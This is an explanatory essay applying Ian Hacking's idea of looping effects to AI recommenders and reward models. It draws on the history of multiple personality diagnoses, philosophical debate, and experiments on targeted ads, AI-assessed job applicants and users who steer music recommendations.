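# Looping effects: how categorising people through AI preference models changes the people categorised

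## What is a looping effect, and where could one arise in an AI preference model?

A looping effect occurs when classifying people changes them, and the change in turn alters the classification or what it describes. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking (1936–2023) named the process while studying psychiatric diagnoses. Unlike a mineral, a patient can learn how experts describe her, and she may conform to the description or resist it. Experts who later study people with that diagnosis are therefore studying people it has already helped to shape.

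Software now sorts people as well. Video sites and shops predict what each visitor will choose, and the companies that build chatbots train them on predictions of which answers people will approve of. The prediction determines how the system treats the person, the person reacts, and engineers fit the next version to data that include the reaction. In principle, this is the loop Hacking described. It is harder to tell whether the process changes what people want, and doing so requires care in identifying exactly what has changed.

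### Hacking's account, 1986 to 2007

In "Making Up People", a talk he gave at Stanford in 1983 and published in 1986, Hacking argued that a kind of person sometimes comes into being at the same time as other people invent the kind. He called this dynamic nominalism, and he thought two older views had missed such cases. Traditional nominalists hold that stars have nothing in common except that we call them stars, while realists hold that the world comes already sorted and that we discover the sorting. Fellows (2023), in *Making Up a Mimic*, retells an example Hacking borrowed from Sartre, the French café waiter or *garçon de café*. A person can be one only in a certain place and period, and someone who played the part in a McDonald's would not succeed in being one. On Hacking's view, the available classifications affect even what a person might have become.

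The 1986 paper also described two directions of influence. Experts exert influence from above by labelling people, and the people labelled exert it from below through their own behaviour. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, points out that Hacking later dropped this distinction.

"The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" (1995) joined the two directions into a loop. Hacking was arguing against the hope that psychology and psychiatry would find classifications as good for prediction as those of chemistry. People, unlike sulphur, can react to how they are classified, so a description that was accurate when an expert wrote it can go out of date partly because the expert wrote it. Hacking did not predict how people would change. In *Rewriting the Soul*, published the same year, he wrote that people often grow into the description but may also go their own way or rebel.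 His standard example of rebellion was homosexuality, which doctors defined as a medical condition in the late nineteenth century. Gay liberation later took control of the definition from them.

By the time of his 2006 British Academy lecture, Hacking had given up the phrase "human kinds" as confused. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) replaced it with a list of five things that affect one another: a classification; the people to whom it applies; the institutions that use it, such as clinics and schools; the knowledge about those people that the institutions teach and spread; and the experts who produce and use that knowledge. He called the list banal but thought he needed it because philosophers, himself included, tend to write as if a name affected people by itself. The "knowledge" in this list need not be true, since assumptions that everyone later regards as terrible mistakes affect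 people just as much as sound ones do.

The last step is revision, and the lecture's clearest example of it is autism. Leo Kanner introduced the diagnosis of infantile autism in 1943 for a rare childhood disorder. Some of the children who received it grew up with nearly full command of language and enough social skill to get by. Hacking argued that their development changed the concept of autism, and adults who had not been diagnosed as children could then recognise themselves in the new version. A looping effect can occur even when a condition has a biological cause, and Hacking took it for granted that there were autistic children before Kanner.

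### Multiple personality disorder

Multiple personality, the case Hacking studied longest, is a purer example. Psychiatrists had described patients with two or more personalities in the nineteenth century, but they published hardly any case reports between 1920 and 1970, according to *Beyond the Impasse*. One patient from that period, who had three personalities, became famous under the name Eve and was the subject of a film. Many patients diagnosed after the film also had three. A later patient, Sybil, had sixteen and was the subject of a bestselling book and another film. Citing *Rewriting the Soul*, Fellows reports that the average number of personalities per patient jumped from three to sixteen. In the lecture, Hacking put the average at seventeen within a decade of the first cases with two or three.

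In his account, a few psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis around 1970, and unhappy people began to show the symptoms that the psychiatrists expected. The symptoms then grew stranger, and patients showed more personalities. Therapists came to see the larger numbers as typical of the disorder and made drawing out more personalities a part of therapy, so the next patient met a clinician who expected even more personalities. Therapists also settled on a cause, repressed sexual abuse in early childhood, and patients then recovered memories of it.

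All five elements of the list played a part. *Revisiting False-Positive and Imitated Dissociative Identity Disorder* dates the official classification to 1980, when the diagnosis entered DSM-III, the American manual of mental disorders. The institutions included a learned society, weekend courses for therapists and afternoon talk shows, and one of the "facts" in circulation was that five per cent of the population had the disorder. Hacking (1992), in *Severals*, described the movement as a pyramid. A few psychiatrists at the top diagnosed hundreds of patients. Psychologists and social workers were in the middle, and patients at the bottom ran self-help groups and newsletters. In 1983 Hacking had said confidently that there would never be "split bars" to match gay bars, but he visited one in 1991.

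The category changed again in 1994, when the manual's new edition renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder. Clinicians stopped expecting patients to have several fully distinct personalities, and patients stopped presenting them.

This history has no control group and can be read in more than one way. A believer in the diagnosis will say that such patients had always existed and doctors had failed to notice them, while a sceptic will say that nobody ever had the disorder. Hacking avoided this dispute by making the more modest claim that in 1955 people did not experience themselves as multiples, or deal with their families and employers as multiples, and in 1985 some did. The record supports that claim well. It gives less support to the stronger claim that the diagnosis produced the symptoms, since a therapist who asks for longer may also find more symptoms that were already there.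 The World Health Organization's diagnostic handbook, ICD-10, noted a controversy over how far the disorder is iatrogenic, meaning caused by treatment.

*The Classification of Hysteria and Related Disorders* summarises work by Pope and colleagues, who found that articles on dissociative identity disorder and on repressed memory rose sharply in the 1980s, peaked in the late 1990s and fell to about a quarter of the peak by the early 2000s, while output on 25 other psychiatric disorders held steady or rose slowly. That pattern looks like a fashion, but article counts measure professional interest, not the number of patients. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* cites the current American manual's estimate that 1.5% of adults have the disorder in any one year, which counts against the view that the illness came and went.

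Tsou accepts multiple personality as a real looping effect but doubts that there are nearly as many others as Hacking supposed. He argues that Hacking conflated looping effects with classificatory feedback, in which people change in response to being classified. This feedback is only the first half of a loop. A diagnosis of depression will probably change how a patient feels and acts, yet the criteria for depression may stay the same. In a full loop, the change in people must also change the category, or at least what the category describes. Philosophers disagree about how often that happens and whether people must know of the classification for it to happen.

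### Two preference models

A preference model learns from behaviour or feedback to predict what a person will choose or approve of. It is part of a value learner, an AI system that infers what people want and acts on those inferences. The rest of the system uses the model's predictions to, for example, rank videos or write a reply.

A common design for a video site gives every viewer a list of numbers, the user vector, and every video a list of the same length, the item vector. To score a video for a viewer, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Real lists have dozens or hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose a viewer's vector is (0.8, 0.1), a cookery video's is (0.9, 0.2) and a football clip's is (0.1, 0.9). The cookery video scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and the football clip scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17, so the site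 puts the cookery video at the top of the page.

Nobody decides what the entries mean. Training starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until high scores go to the videos that people watched. An engineer who inspects the result may conclude that the first entry relates to food, or may find no description that fits.

Chatbot developers use a different sort of preference model, the reward model. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and collect a great many of these comparisons. A neural network then learns to give each answer a single number r, its reward, such that the numbers fit the choices. The usual link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

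P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If answer a has a reward of 2 and answer b a reward of 1, then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the probability that a person prefers a is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the gap. Training runs the calculation in reverse, so if people chose a over b in 73 of 100 comparisons, the network should end up with a gap of about 1. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that earn high rewards.

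A choice model is an assumed rule of this type, which links a person's hidden preferences to their observable choices. The results depend heavily on this rule because the preferences themselves never appear in the data. Suppose the 73% rises to 88% a year later. The formula would then give a gap of 2, as if people's preference for a over b had doubled in strength. The same rise would appear if their preferences had not changed and they had started choosing less erratically.

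### What counts as a category

A category in a preference model is any grouping that the model applies to a person. It can be an explicit label ("parent"), a segment that a marketing team has drawn up, or, unlike a category written on a clinic's form, an inferred type that has no name.

A preference model can group people without naming the groups. Each viewer on the video site has their own vector, but viewers whose vectors lie close together get nearly the same page. The site treats them as one sort of person, even if no one could say which sort. Hacking offers a good parallel in the body mass index. The index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, is a continuous scale. In 1998 the World Health Organization drew lines across it at 25 and 30, and the overweight and the obese became two kinds of people. A recommender draws a similar line each time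 it cuts off a ranking at the ten videos that fit on a screen.

A reward model can put everyone in one group. The 73 choices for a and 27 for b may come from people who all waver between the two, or from two camps with settled, opposing preferences, and a model with one reward per answer fits both cases equally well. Its only category is the typical rater, and a chatbot trained on it will treat everyone as a typical rater. Some reward models, however, infer separate types of user.

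Hacking's five elements mostly carry over to a recommender, with users as the people classified, companies as the institutions, and engineers as the experts. The knowledge fits poorly. Anybody could read *Sybil*, whereas a recommender's knowledge consists of millions of numbers that nobody teaches and hardly anyone could read. Hacking's loop worked through the way people experience themselves, and a type without a name gives a person nothing to recognise or live up to. But he also mentioned a rival view, that treatments change people and ideas do not. On that view a recommender could still change its users, because it gives them a great deal of treatment, though few ideas about themselves.

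### Four things that may change

The claim that such a system "changes people" could mean four different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The system directly sets only what a person sees. Once the site has given a viewer a high score for cookery, it fills the page with cookery, even if the viewer scrolls past all of it.

The person's behaviour may then change, even if their tastes do not. Someone may watch more cookery because the page offers little else, but a person with fixed tastes would also choose differently from a different menu. People also sometimes engage in strategic adaptation, which means changing their behaviour to influence what an algorithm infers, without a change in what they want. For example, a viewer may skip a video they would enjoy so that the site will not recommend many similar ones.

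A third thing that can change is how people describe themselves, and Hacking's material is richest on this. The patients in the split bar had adopted a description of themselves and were living by it. A viewer who looks at the page and decides "I suppose I'm someone who's into food" has done the same on a small scale, and might keep that self-description for years without starting to cook.

The last thing that could change is what the person wants. The clearest sign of this change would be the person choosing differently from the same options, under the same conditions, without considering how the algorithm will interpret the choice. Even then, the system may not be responsible, because tastes also change on their own. Hacking's work on multiple personality gives little guidance here, because his evidence concerns symptoms, memories and identities, and he did not set out to measure desires.

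A preference model's data are mostly about the second of the four. It receives clicks, viewing times and comparisons, and its choice model converts them into statements about the fourth. However, a viewer who came to love cookery programmes and one who gave up looking for anything else can leave identical records. Chatbots are a partial exception, since their users often describe themselves.

### The whole loop

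Fellows argues that machines slow looping down. People could push back against doctors until the label fitted better, but a chatbot or a voice assistant only mimics conversation and cannot revise its labels when someone objects. That holds for a model whose numbers stay fixed. A company that keeps retraining on its users' behaviour does revise its categories, possibly every day, although the revision responds to what people do and not to what they would say about the category if anyone asked them. The circle then has four stages:

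infer → treat → respond → relearn → infer again

1. Infer. From past behaviour the system places the person: the vector (0.8, 0.1), somewhere among the people who watch cookery.
2. Treat. It acts on the placement. Cookery, at 0.74, goes to the top of the page, and football, at 0.17, drops out of sight.
3. Respond. The person watches, ignores, complains or leaves. Any of the last three things on the list above (behaviour, self-description, wants) may change here, or none of them. If the system never learns again, any change that does occur is classificatory feedback and the process ends.
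4. Relearn. The system refits its numbers to the new behaviour. One common rule moves the user vector towards the video just watched, in proportion to how far the prediction fell short. Count a completed viewing as 1, so that the shortfall is 0.26, and let the vector move by half of that times the item vector. It becomes roughly (0.92, 0.13), cookery now scores 0.85 and football 0.21, and the gap between them is wider than before, although the viewer has had no chance to turn football down.

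## Must people know how they are classified, and must the category change too?

The viewer in this example never learns that the site has placed them at (0.8, 0.1). If looping effects happen only to people who know how they are classified, then most of what a preference model does cannot cause them. Whether a preference model causes looping effects also depends on whether the category must change too, and on what counts as a change. Philosophers have argued about both conditions since the 1980s. They were writing about psychiatric patients, dogs and bacteria, but most of their arguments also apply to video sites.

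### Acting under a description

Hacking's main reason for linking looping to awareness came from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) asked what makes an action intentional. Her test was whether the person could give a reason when asked "Why are you doing that?" Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, illustrates the test with someone who is cooking in a shared kitchen and getting in their flatmates' way without noticing. They can give a reason for cooking but not for getting in the way, so their behaviour is intentional only under the first description.

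Hacking applied this to classification. If people can act intentionally only under descriptions, a new classification gives them new ways to act, because it brings new descriptions. After therapists introduced the vocabulary of multiple personality, a patient who used to have mood swings could switch to a "persecutor alter" instead. A user vector such as (0.8, 0.1) does not add new ways to act, because it gives people no description they can intend to fit.

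Cooper rejects Hacking's premise that people can intend only what they can describe. She imagines Ug, who lived before human language and is banging flints together in a cave. Ug may be trying to make music or start a fire, and there is a fact about which he intends, although he could not describe either. Allen, in *Kinds behaving badly*, accepts that Ug needs no words but thinks most of Hacking's argument still holds. To intend music, Ug must be able to tell music from fire, and that is already a way of classifying outcomes. If Allen is right, a viewer can seek out a type of programme that has no name, provided they can tell it apart from other types. Viewers could probably do this for many of the unnamed types in a recommender.

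Hacking did not always require the person classified to be aware of the classification. Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, quotes him as saying that women refugees who speak no English may still, as a group, acquire the characteristics of women refugees because they are classified that way. Hacking also wrote that infants cannot respond to a diagnosis but their families can. Yet when the anthropologist Mary Douglas objected that microbes also change in response to our classifications, he replied that awareness of what we are doing to them is not what makes microbes change. The two positions are compatible if either the person classified or someone around them must be aware of the classification.

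### Dogs and bacteria

Bacteria illustrate Douglas's objection. Doctors classify a bacterium as harmful and attack it with drugs. The surviving strains differ from those the doctors set out to kill, so the doctors revise their labels and treatments, even though the bacteria know nothing about the classification.

Khalidi describes a loop as having two arcs. People act on a classification and thereby change the things classified, and the change then leads people to revise the classification or their beliefs about it. Khalidi's longer example, the domestic dog, has both. People probably began by picking out some wolves as tamer than others, around 15,000 years ago. They bred from the tame ones and trained the young, and over many generations the animals became tamer still. Eventually people needed new categories for them, including a new species and breeds such as the golden retriever.

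Hacking had already answered a case of this sort in 1986, when he objected, writing about tuberculosis, that "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". Khalidi replies that words alone do little to people either. A diagnosis changes patients because clinicians spread it and treat people according to it. This seems right, and it is the most important point in the debate for preference models, since a recommender affects people almost entirely through how it treats them.

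Cooper adds that things affected by a special mechanism are not therefore a special kind of thing. Only people respond to ideas about how others classify them, but only bacteria respond to antibiotics, and nobody concludes that bacteria fall outside the natural order. Hacking suggested that feedback works faster in people. Cooper doubts that people change faster than viruses mutate, and thinks that even if they did, the faster change would only make a category less useful for prediction. Khalidi grants that awareness can speed up a loop, because people who know what others expect can respond within their own lifetimes. A recommender that retrains every day revises its categories quickly even if nobody knows about them, although its users may still change slowly.

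Allen agrees that a loop can occur without awareness but argues that people who are aware of a description can be mistaken about whether it fits them, or can fake it, which dogs and bacteria cannot do. Suppose an autistic woman has read that autistic people dislike changes of routine. She may keep strictly to her own routine even though a change would not upset her. Other autistic people learn to hide their traits. If enough people do either, clinicians may add the resulting behaviour to their description of autism. Allen holds that a wrongly described dog behaves no differently, which looks too strong, since an owner who wrongly believes a dog is vicious may chain it up and make it so. But the dog cannot misread its own description, and neither can a viewer who has never seen theirs. When categories are hidden, people can misjudge or fake only what they can guess about them.

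Cooper, Khalidi and Allen were partly arguing about whether kinds of people differ in principle from natural kinds such as gold or tigers. By 2007 Hacking had abandoned that question because he thought neither class was defined clearly enough for anyone to say whether they were distinct.

### Tsou's four steps

Tsou's main objection concerns the other condition, that the category must change. He reconstructs Hacking's argument in four steps:

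1. People are aware of how others classify them, and they react to it.
2. Classifications in the human sciences therefore change the experiences and behaviour of the people classified. This is classificatory feedback.
3. Experts must revise the classifications to keep up with those changes. This is the looping effect.
4. The things that the human sciences classify are therefore inherently unstable.

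Tsou accepts the first two steps but denies that the third follows. Someone who learns that they have HIV may feel stressed or stigmatised and live differently afterwards, but this gives doctors no reason to redefine HIV or diagnose it differently. He argues that a real loop requires the classification to change a significant number of people in the same way, and to change them enough that the old criteria or stereotype no longer fit. If only some of them change, the result may be a new subtype. He suggests that this has happened with depression. Western patients typically express it as guilt and Chinese patients as headaches, dizziness and lack of energy, although a common core of symptoms appears everywhere.

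Tsou reads Hacking as claiming that the third step always holds, but admits that a weaker reading is possible. In 1999 Hacking wrote only that social science classifications are "mostly" of the looping sort. On the weaker reading, Tsou and Hacking disagree about how common loops are, which is a question for case studies.

An example shows why Tsou requires the change to be uniform. Suppose a site has a segment of 100 viewers who watch an average of five hours of cookery shows a week, and it fills their pages with more of them. Fifty viewers go up to six hours, and the other fifty get bored and drop to four. The site has changed every viewer's behaviour, but the average is still five hours, so a model that stores one average for the segment needs no revision. If all 100 had gone up to six hours, the stored average would have been an hour too low.

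A user vector, however, covers only one person, so other people's changes cannot cancel theirs out. Any lasting change in what the person watches will move the vector at the next retraining. The step that Tsou finds doubtful in psychiatry is therefore almost automatic in a personalised recommender.

This also makes revision much weaker evidence of a loop. Psychiatrists change a diagnostic manual rarely and for stated reasons, whereas a recommender's numbers change all the time. Vesterinen (2021), in *Identifying the Explanatory Domain of the Looping Effect*, points out that people in a category can change for reasons unrelated to the classification, and such changes are not looping effects even if they force a revision. A viewer's vector may change because they have had a baby, for example. It may also change when the viewer has not. Cooper compares a woman who slims because of images of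 the ideal figure with an old photograph of the first Miss World, who looks plump by today's standards. The woman has changed, but the photograph looks different only because the people looking at it have changed. A retrained model may likewise give an unchanged viewer a new score because other people's viewing has altered the item vectors.

### Do tastes have an anchor?

Tsou expects many categories to survive feedback because they refer to biological kinds, whose members share internal properties that do not depend on what anyone calls them. People with Down syndrome have an extra twenty-first chromosome. Infants with the metabolic disorder PKU benefit from a diet low in phenylalanine. He counts some psychological categories, such as introversion, as biological kinds too, citing the finding that introverts salivate more than extraverts in response to a lemon drop. Conventional groups, such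 as police officers and widows, are at the other extreme. Tsou accepts that categories are more likely to loop when their typical features depend on people imitating stereotypes and adopting roles.

Most categories of taste seem closer to that end. People who like cookery programmes are not known to share a distinctive chromosome or virus. A few tastes may be partly anchored, as a preference for quiet evenings might be in introversion, but Tsou's main reason for expecting stability does not apply to the rest.

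Tsou's argument leaves open whether tastes loop, because tastes can be stable for other reasons. Someone who cooks for four children every evening has a reason to watch cookery programmes that does not come from any ranking. Vesterinen, drawing on the philosopher Ron Mallon, notes that social roles can become entrenched in institutions and material surroundings, and the same could be true of tastes. Only measurement can show how easily a given taste changes.

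Biological kinds can also be unstable. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to drugs. Fagerberg argues in *Reactive Natural Kinds and Varieties of Dependence* that many diseases appear to be both natural and reactive kinds. Tsou himself describes how growers moved cannabis to hidden sites and produced much stronger strains after governments classified it as an illegal drug. Botanists now disagree about whether cannabis is one species or several.

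### When people come to fit the category

The requirement that experts revise the category can awkwardly exclude cases where a person changes to match it. Suppose a site overestimates how much a viewer likes cookery and fills the page with it, and the viewer comes to like cookery as much as predicted. The prediction is now correct, so the model needs no revision, and on Tsou's test this is only classificatory feedback.

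Vesterinen's account covers this case. He calls feedback congruent when it brings people and their classification into line, or keeps them there, and incongruent when it drives them apart. His main example of congruent feedback comes from a 2015 study by the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann and colleagues, who compared the voices people with schizophrenia hear in the United States, Ghana and India. The American voices were harsher, while those in Ghana and India could be playful or offer guidance. Vesterinen suggests one cause is the American expectation that schizophrenia is chronic and devastating. In the other two countries, patients and their families rarely knew or remembered the diagnosis. The explanation is plausible, but the three countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the label.

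Incongruent feedback often begins when people find that a label does not fit or carries a stigma. Vesterinen cites research in which people with anorexia tended to deny the label openly, while people with bulimia found theirs more meaningful. He also distinguishes both types of feedback from reactions to a label's status, which do not change the underlying condition. According to Hacking, once hallucinations became central to the diagnosis of schizophrenia, patients stopped reporting them. The experts' data changed and hallucinations came to matter less in the diagnosis, but patients may still have been hearing voices. People who strategically adapt their behaviour on a video site can mislead engineers in the same way.

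Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, argues that the mechanisms behind both change and stability in such categories are systematically hard to understand and predict. Vesterinen thinks researchers can often identify these mechanisms, within limits, for a particular place and period. Both treat stability as something that needs explaining, which is the better approach for preference models because a prediction that stays accurate may describe a settled taste or one that the system is helping to maintain. A loop can therefore be complete even if nobody rewrites the category, as long as what the category describes has changed.

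### The overt and covert routes

A classification can affect people by an overt or a covert route. On the overt route, they learn the label and respond to it. On the covert route, other people or a system treat them according to a classification they may never learn. The terms come from *Making and Breaking Human Kinds*, a Cosmos Institute essay that applies Hacking's ideas to AI. Its overt example is a pupil whom teachers call "gifted" or "slow". Its covert examples include someone who begins to behave like an authority because everyone treats them as an expert, and a Netflix subscriber whom the service classifies as a fan of *Downton Abbey*.

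In one of these covert examples, the supposed expert notices other people's deference and infers roughly how they have been classified, even though nobody has named the category. In the other, the subscriber might simply see more costume dramas and get used to them, much as a dog gets used to people. The essay offers no data on how often either happens.

Khalidi would call the covert route a looping effect as long as both arcs are present, because he argues that neither awareness nor intention is necessary. Vesterinen would too, if the treatment changes the behaviour that the category describes. He mentions Hacking's example of a child diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder whose school puts them in a stimulant-free classroom, which can affect the child even if they don't know why they are there. Allen agrees that loops can run through other people and institutions, but thinks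 that self-aware people can produce a wider range of effects. Cooper mostly writes of "feedback", and her argument doesn't exclude the covert route.

The first step in Tsou's account mentions awareness, but he points out that Hacking counted indirect effects in the case of autism, and argues that anyone who does so must also count cannabis. He would therefore accept the covert route as looping where it forces a revision of the category, and call the rest classificatory feedback. Hacking is the hardest to place, because his remarks on refugees and autistic children favour the covert route, while his replies about microbes and vaccines count against it.

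Unnamed types raise a difficulty that none of these philosophers had to face. Khalidi says that somebody must be aware of the classification, at least the people who devised and used it. The first dog breeders knew the difference between tame and wild, but the engineers of a recommender may not know what a group of viewers has in common. On a strict reading of Khalidi, such a group is not a classification, and its effects are not looping effects. But he also allows that the early breeders may have classified wolves only implicitly and selected them without meaning to. On a more generous reading based on this, an unnamed type counts as a classification because the system treats its members alike and adjusts to how they respond. The generous reading is better here, because a change in someone's tastes is the same change whether or not an engineer could have named the group.

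People can also move from the covert route to the overt one by learning how they have been classified. The Cosmos Institute essay describes a page deep in Twitter's settings that lists the interests the site has inferred for each user; its author's list included Arsenal and capybaras. Learning a label can strengthen or weaken its effect. A viewer who finds "cookery" on such a list might buy better knives or start skipping cookery videos. Alex Gillespie and Brady Wagoner describe a similar split in *The looping effects of psychological theories* (2025). People who learn about memory techniques tend to adopt them, which strengthens the theory behind them, while people who learn how persuasion works may resist it.

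## Do people change when they learn how an algorithm sees them?

The viewer who buys better knives is an invented example, but researchers have tested the overt route in experiments. In the best of these, they give everyone the same advertisement, the same questions, or songs from the same random pool, and vary only what they tell people about the algorithm. If the groups respond differently, the cause is probably what people believe about the algorithm.

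### Growing into the label

Advertisers who use behavioural targeting choose ads based on people's searches, clicks and purchases. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) ran four studies of people who believed an ad had been chosen for them this way. The participants began to describe themselves more as the ad implied, and this affected what they said they would buy.

In a study described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students spent ten minutes on the internet and then saw the same ad for Eatery 21, an invented restaurant with "sophisticated" food. The researchers told some students that the ad was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on details such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no such explanation. The students then rated how likely they were to buy a discount coupon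 for the restaurant. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?* reports average ratings, on a seven-point scale, of 4.18 in the browsing group, 3.39 in the age-and-gender group and 3.56 among the rest.

So it was not enough for students to know that an advertiser had targeted them. People can learn what an advertiser has concluded about them from an ad based on their browsing, whereas an ad based on their age shows only what advertisers think of their age group. Summers and colleagues call an ad based on browsing an implied social label. They compare its effect, in The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, to an older finding that people were more likely to donate a second time if someone had called them charitable after their first donation.

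Other studies in the series measured self-description more directly. Among 197 people who saw an ad for a luxury watch, those who believed the ad was targeted at them rated their own sophistication at 5.15 out of 7, and those who did not rated it at 4.36. Just thinking about sophistication explains little of this gap, because people prompted to think about it before the ad averaged only 4.54. An ad for an environmentally friendly speaker produced a smaller gap, 4.71 against 4.44, on a questionnaire about green habits. People who believed this ad reflected their behaviour also became more interested in donating to an environmental charity.

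These effects appeared only when people knew that the targeting used their own behaviour. In ordinary browsing, people often don't know this. Advertisers mark behaviourally targeted ads with a small blue triangle, but Ohio State University notes that few people seem to know what it means.

The label also had to be close to how people already behaved. In another of the studies, 269 adults reported how much they liked outdoor pursuits and then saw a hot chocolate ad with either an outdoor or an indoor theme. Supposedly targeted outdoor ads had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. Among people with little interest who saw the indoor ad, those who believed it was targeted rated themselves 2.23 out of 7 for outdoorsiness, while those who did not rated themselves 3.71. This gap of 1.48 points is nearly twice the gap for the watch. HubSpot's *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think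 About Ourselves* quotes the researchers' explanation that an accurate ad can make people who dislike the outdoors feel that they like it even less. The results suggest that a plausible label mainly pushes people further in a direction they already lean, which would widen the difference between people who like the outdoors and people who don't.

People can come to find a label plausible after they see it, so the need for plausibility protects them less than it might seem to. *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) cites two studies of people who looked at the interests ad systems had inferred for them. When an entry surprised them, many assumed it must reflect something they had done online, even if they couldn't remember doing it. Some tried to justify entries that were wrong.

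Petro also tested whether unflattering ads, such as those for weight-loss products and wrinkle creams, have a similar effect. The experiment had 120 participants in five groups (about 24 per group) and found "some support" for a temporary shift in how people saw themselves, but none for Petro's proposed mechanism, that personalised ads make people feel they have an audience. Summers and colleagues had expected unflattering labels to have little effect, and B&T's *Targeted ads impacting self esteem* quotes them as saying that negative labels had minimal impact in earlier research. Petro also describes a 2018 study by French in which career recommendations based on women's Facebook data affected how the women saw themselves. Neither study repeats any of the four original studies, so they support the general idea more than the specific numbers.

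In Vesterinen's terms, this is congruent feedback, because people moved towards the label. The change may not last. Psychologists distinguish a stable core self-concept from a working self-concept that shifts with the situation, and Petro notes that such studies usually measure the working one.

### Presenting oneself to suit an AI

Job applicants may never learn how an algorithm has classified them, but they may know that it will classify them, and they can guess what it rewards. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report twelve studies with 13,342 participants. They found that people stress their analytical side when they think an AI is judging them, which the researchers call the AI assessment effect.

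Their most informative study followed 1,138 people through two sessions at least four days apart. In the first, the researchers told some participants that an AI would assess them, told others that a human would, and asked the rest just to describe themselves. Everyone then rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. The averages were 5.85 for those expecting an AI assessor, 5.60 for those expecting a human and 5.42 for those expecting neither. People therefore adjusted their answers for either assessor, but more than twice as much for an AI. The gap between the AI and human groups was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26).

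In the second session, people who switched from a human assessor to an AI described themselves as more analytical than before, and people who switched from an AI to a human described themselves as less analytical. The drop after switching to a human suggests that the AI had not lastingly changed how people think, or even how they see themselves.

In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, and their ranking decided whether they could join a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 18 for an even mix and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median total was 18 for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for people who expected an algorithm.

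The effect depends on people's belief that AI prioritises analytical attributes over intuitive ones. When 513 people rated how strongly their assessor would do this, the average was 5.79 out of 7 for an AI and 4.19 for a human. To test whether this belief mattered, Goergen and colleagues asked some people in an experiment with 2,321 participants to consider how their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. Those people ranked their attributes much as they would have for a human. In another experiment, with 2,370 participants, some people had to write down a reason why an algorithm might focus on emotions and intuition. They then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human. These results are good evidence that the belief causes the effect, because the experiments changed what people believed about the algorithm while keeping it as the assessor.

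The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. The researchers posted two advertisements for an event planner on Upwork, a site for freelancers, which differed only in whether they mentioned an AI or a human assessor. They received 278 valid applications. Applicants rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for being analytical when the assessor was an AI and 4.02 when it was a human, but the researchers could not guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned to the two advertisements.

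A shift of this size can still affect who gets hired. If an employer required a score above 6 for analytical approach, 27% of the participants in the two-session study would have got the job only under AI assessment. The shift also meets one of Tsou's conditions for a loop, because people moved in the same direction on average. A company that fitted a hiring model to their answers might have to revise its picture of a typical applicant, even if applicants thought the same way as before. Psychiatrists had the same problem with patients who stopped reporting hallucinations.

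In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), de Bellis says, "We become what we believe AI wants to see." The experiments show only that people present themselves as what they believe AI wants to see.

### Steering the algorithm

People also adjust their behaviour just to get better song recommendations, even when nobody is assessing them. This strategic adaptation is hard to detect on a real music service because the recommendations change along with the behaviour. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by building their own music player and choosing the songs at random, so that nothing people did affected what they heard next.

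The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those with technical faults, failed attention checks or extreme results. Each person had two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. A control group was told nothing about the weighting. Separately, the researchers had told half of all participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population.

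People who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes gave an average of 11.7, compared with 6.4 among people who thought it tracked listening time. The researchers' abstract reports a ratio of 1.9, although these averages give about 1.8.

An obvious worry is that participants were trying to please the experimenter, since a remark that likes matter could sound like a request for more of them. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this:

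- People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and clicked 6.9 more times on the player's other controls. Each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, and neither description indicated which actions counted.
- People changed behaviour that their instructions did not mention. Those who had heard that listening time mattered gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than the control group.
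- Age groups responded differently. When they expected recommendations, people under 35 mainly skipped more songs, while older people mainly used the other buttons more. Only the difference in skipping was statistically clear.

The effect of expecting recommendations is the hardest of these to explain as politeness, although people may have taken more interest in a task that promised them something. But if people steer the algorithm strategically, information about how it works should have less effect on those who expect no recommendations, because they have nothing to gain. The researchers found no strong evidence of such a difference, which they call surprising. One possible explanation is habit, since people who steer Spotify every day may do the same in an experiment even when they gain nothing from it.

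The researchers also asked people whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. One person had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Another sometimes leaves the room while YouTube is playing to avoid being pigeonholed, and a third keeps many YouTube accounts so that links from friends won't affect their recommendations. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% is rough, because it had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions and the question suggested examples of tactics.

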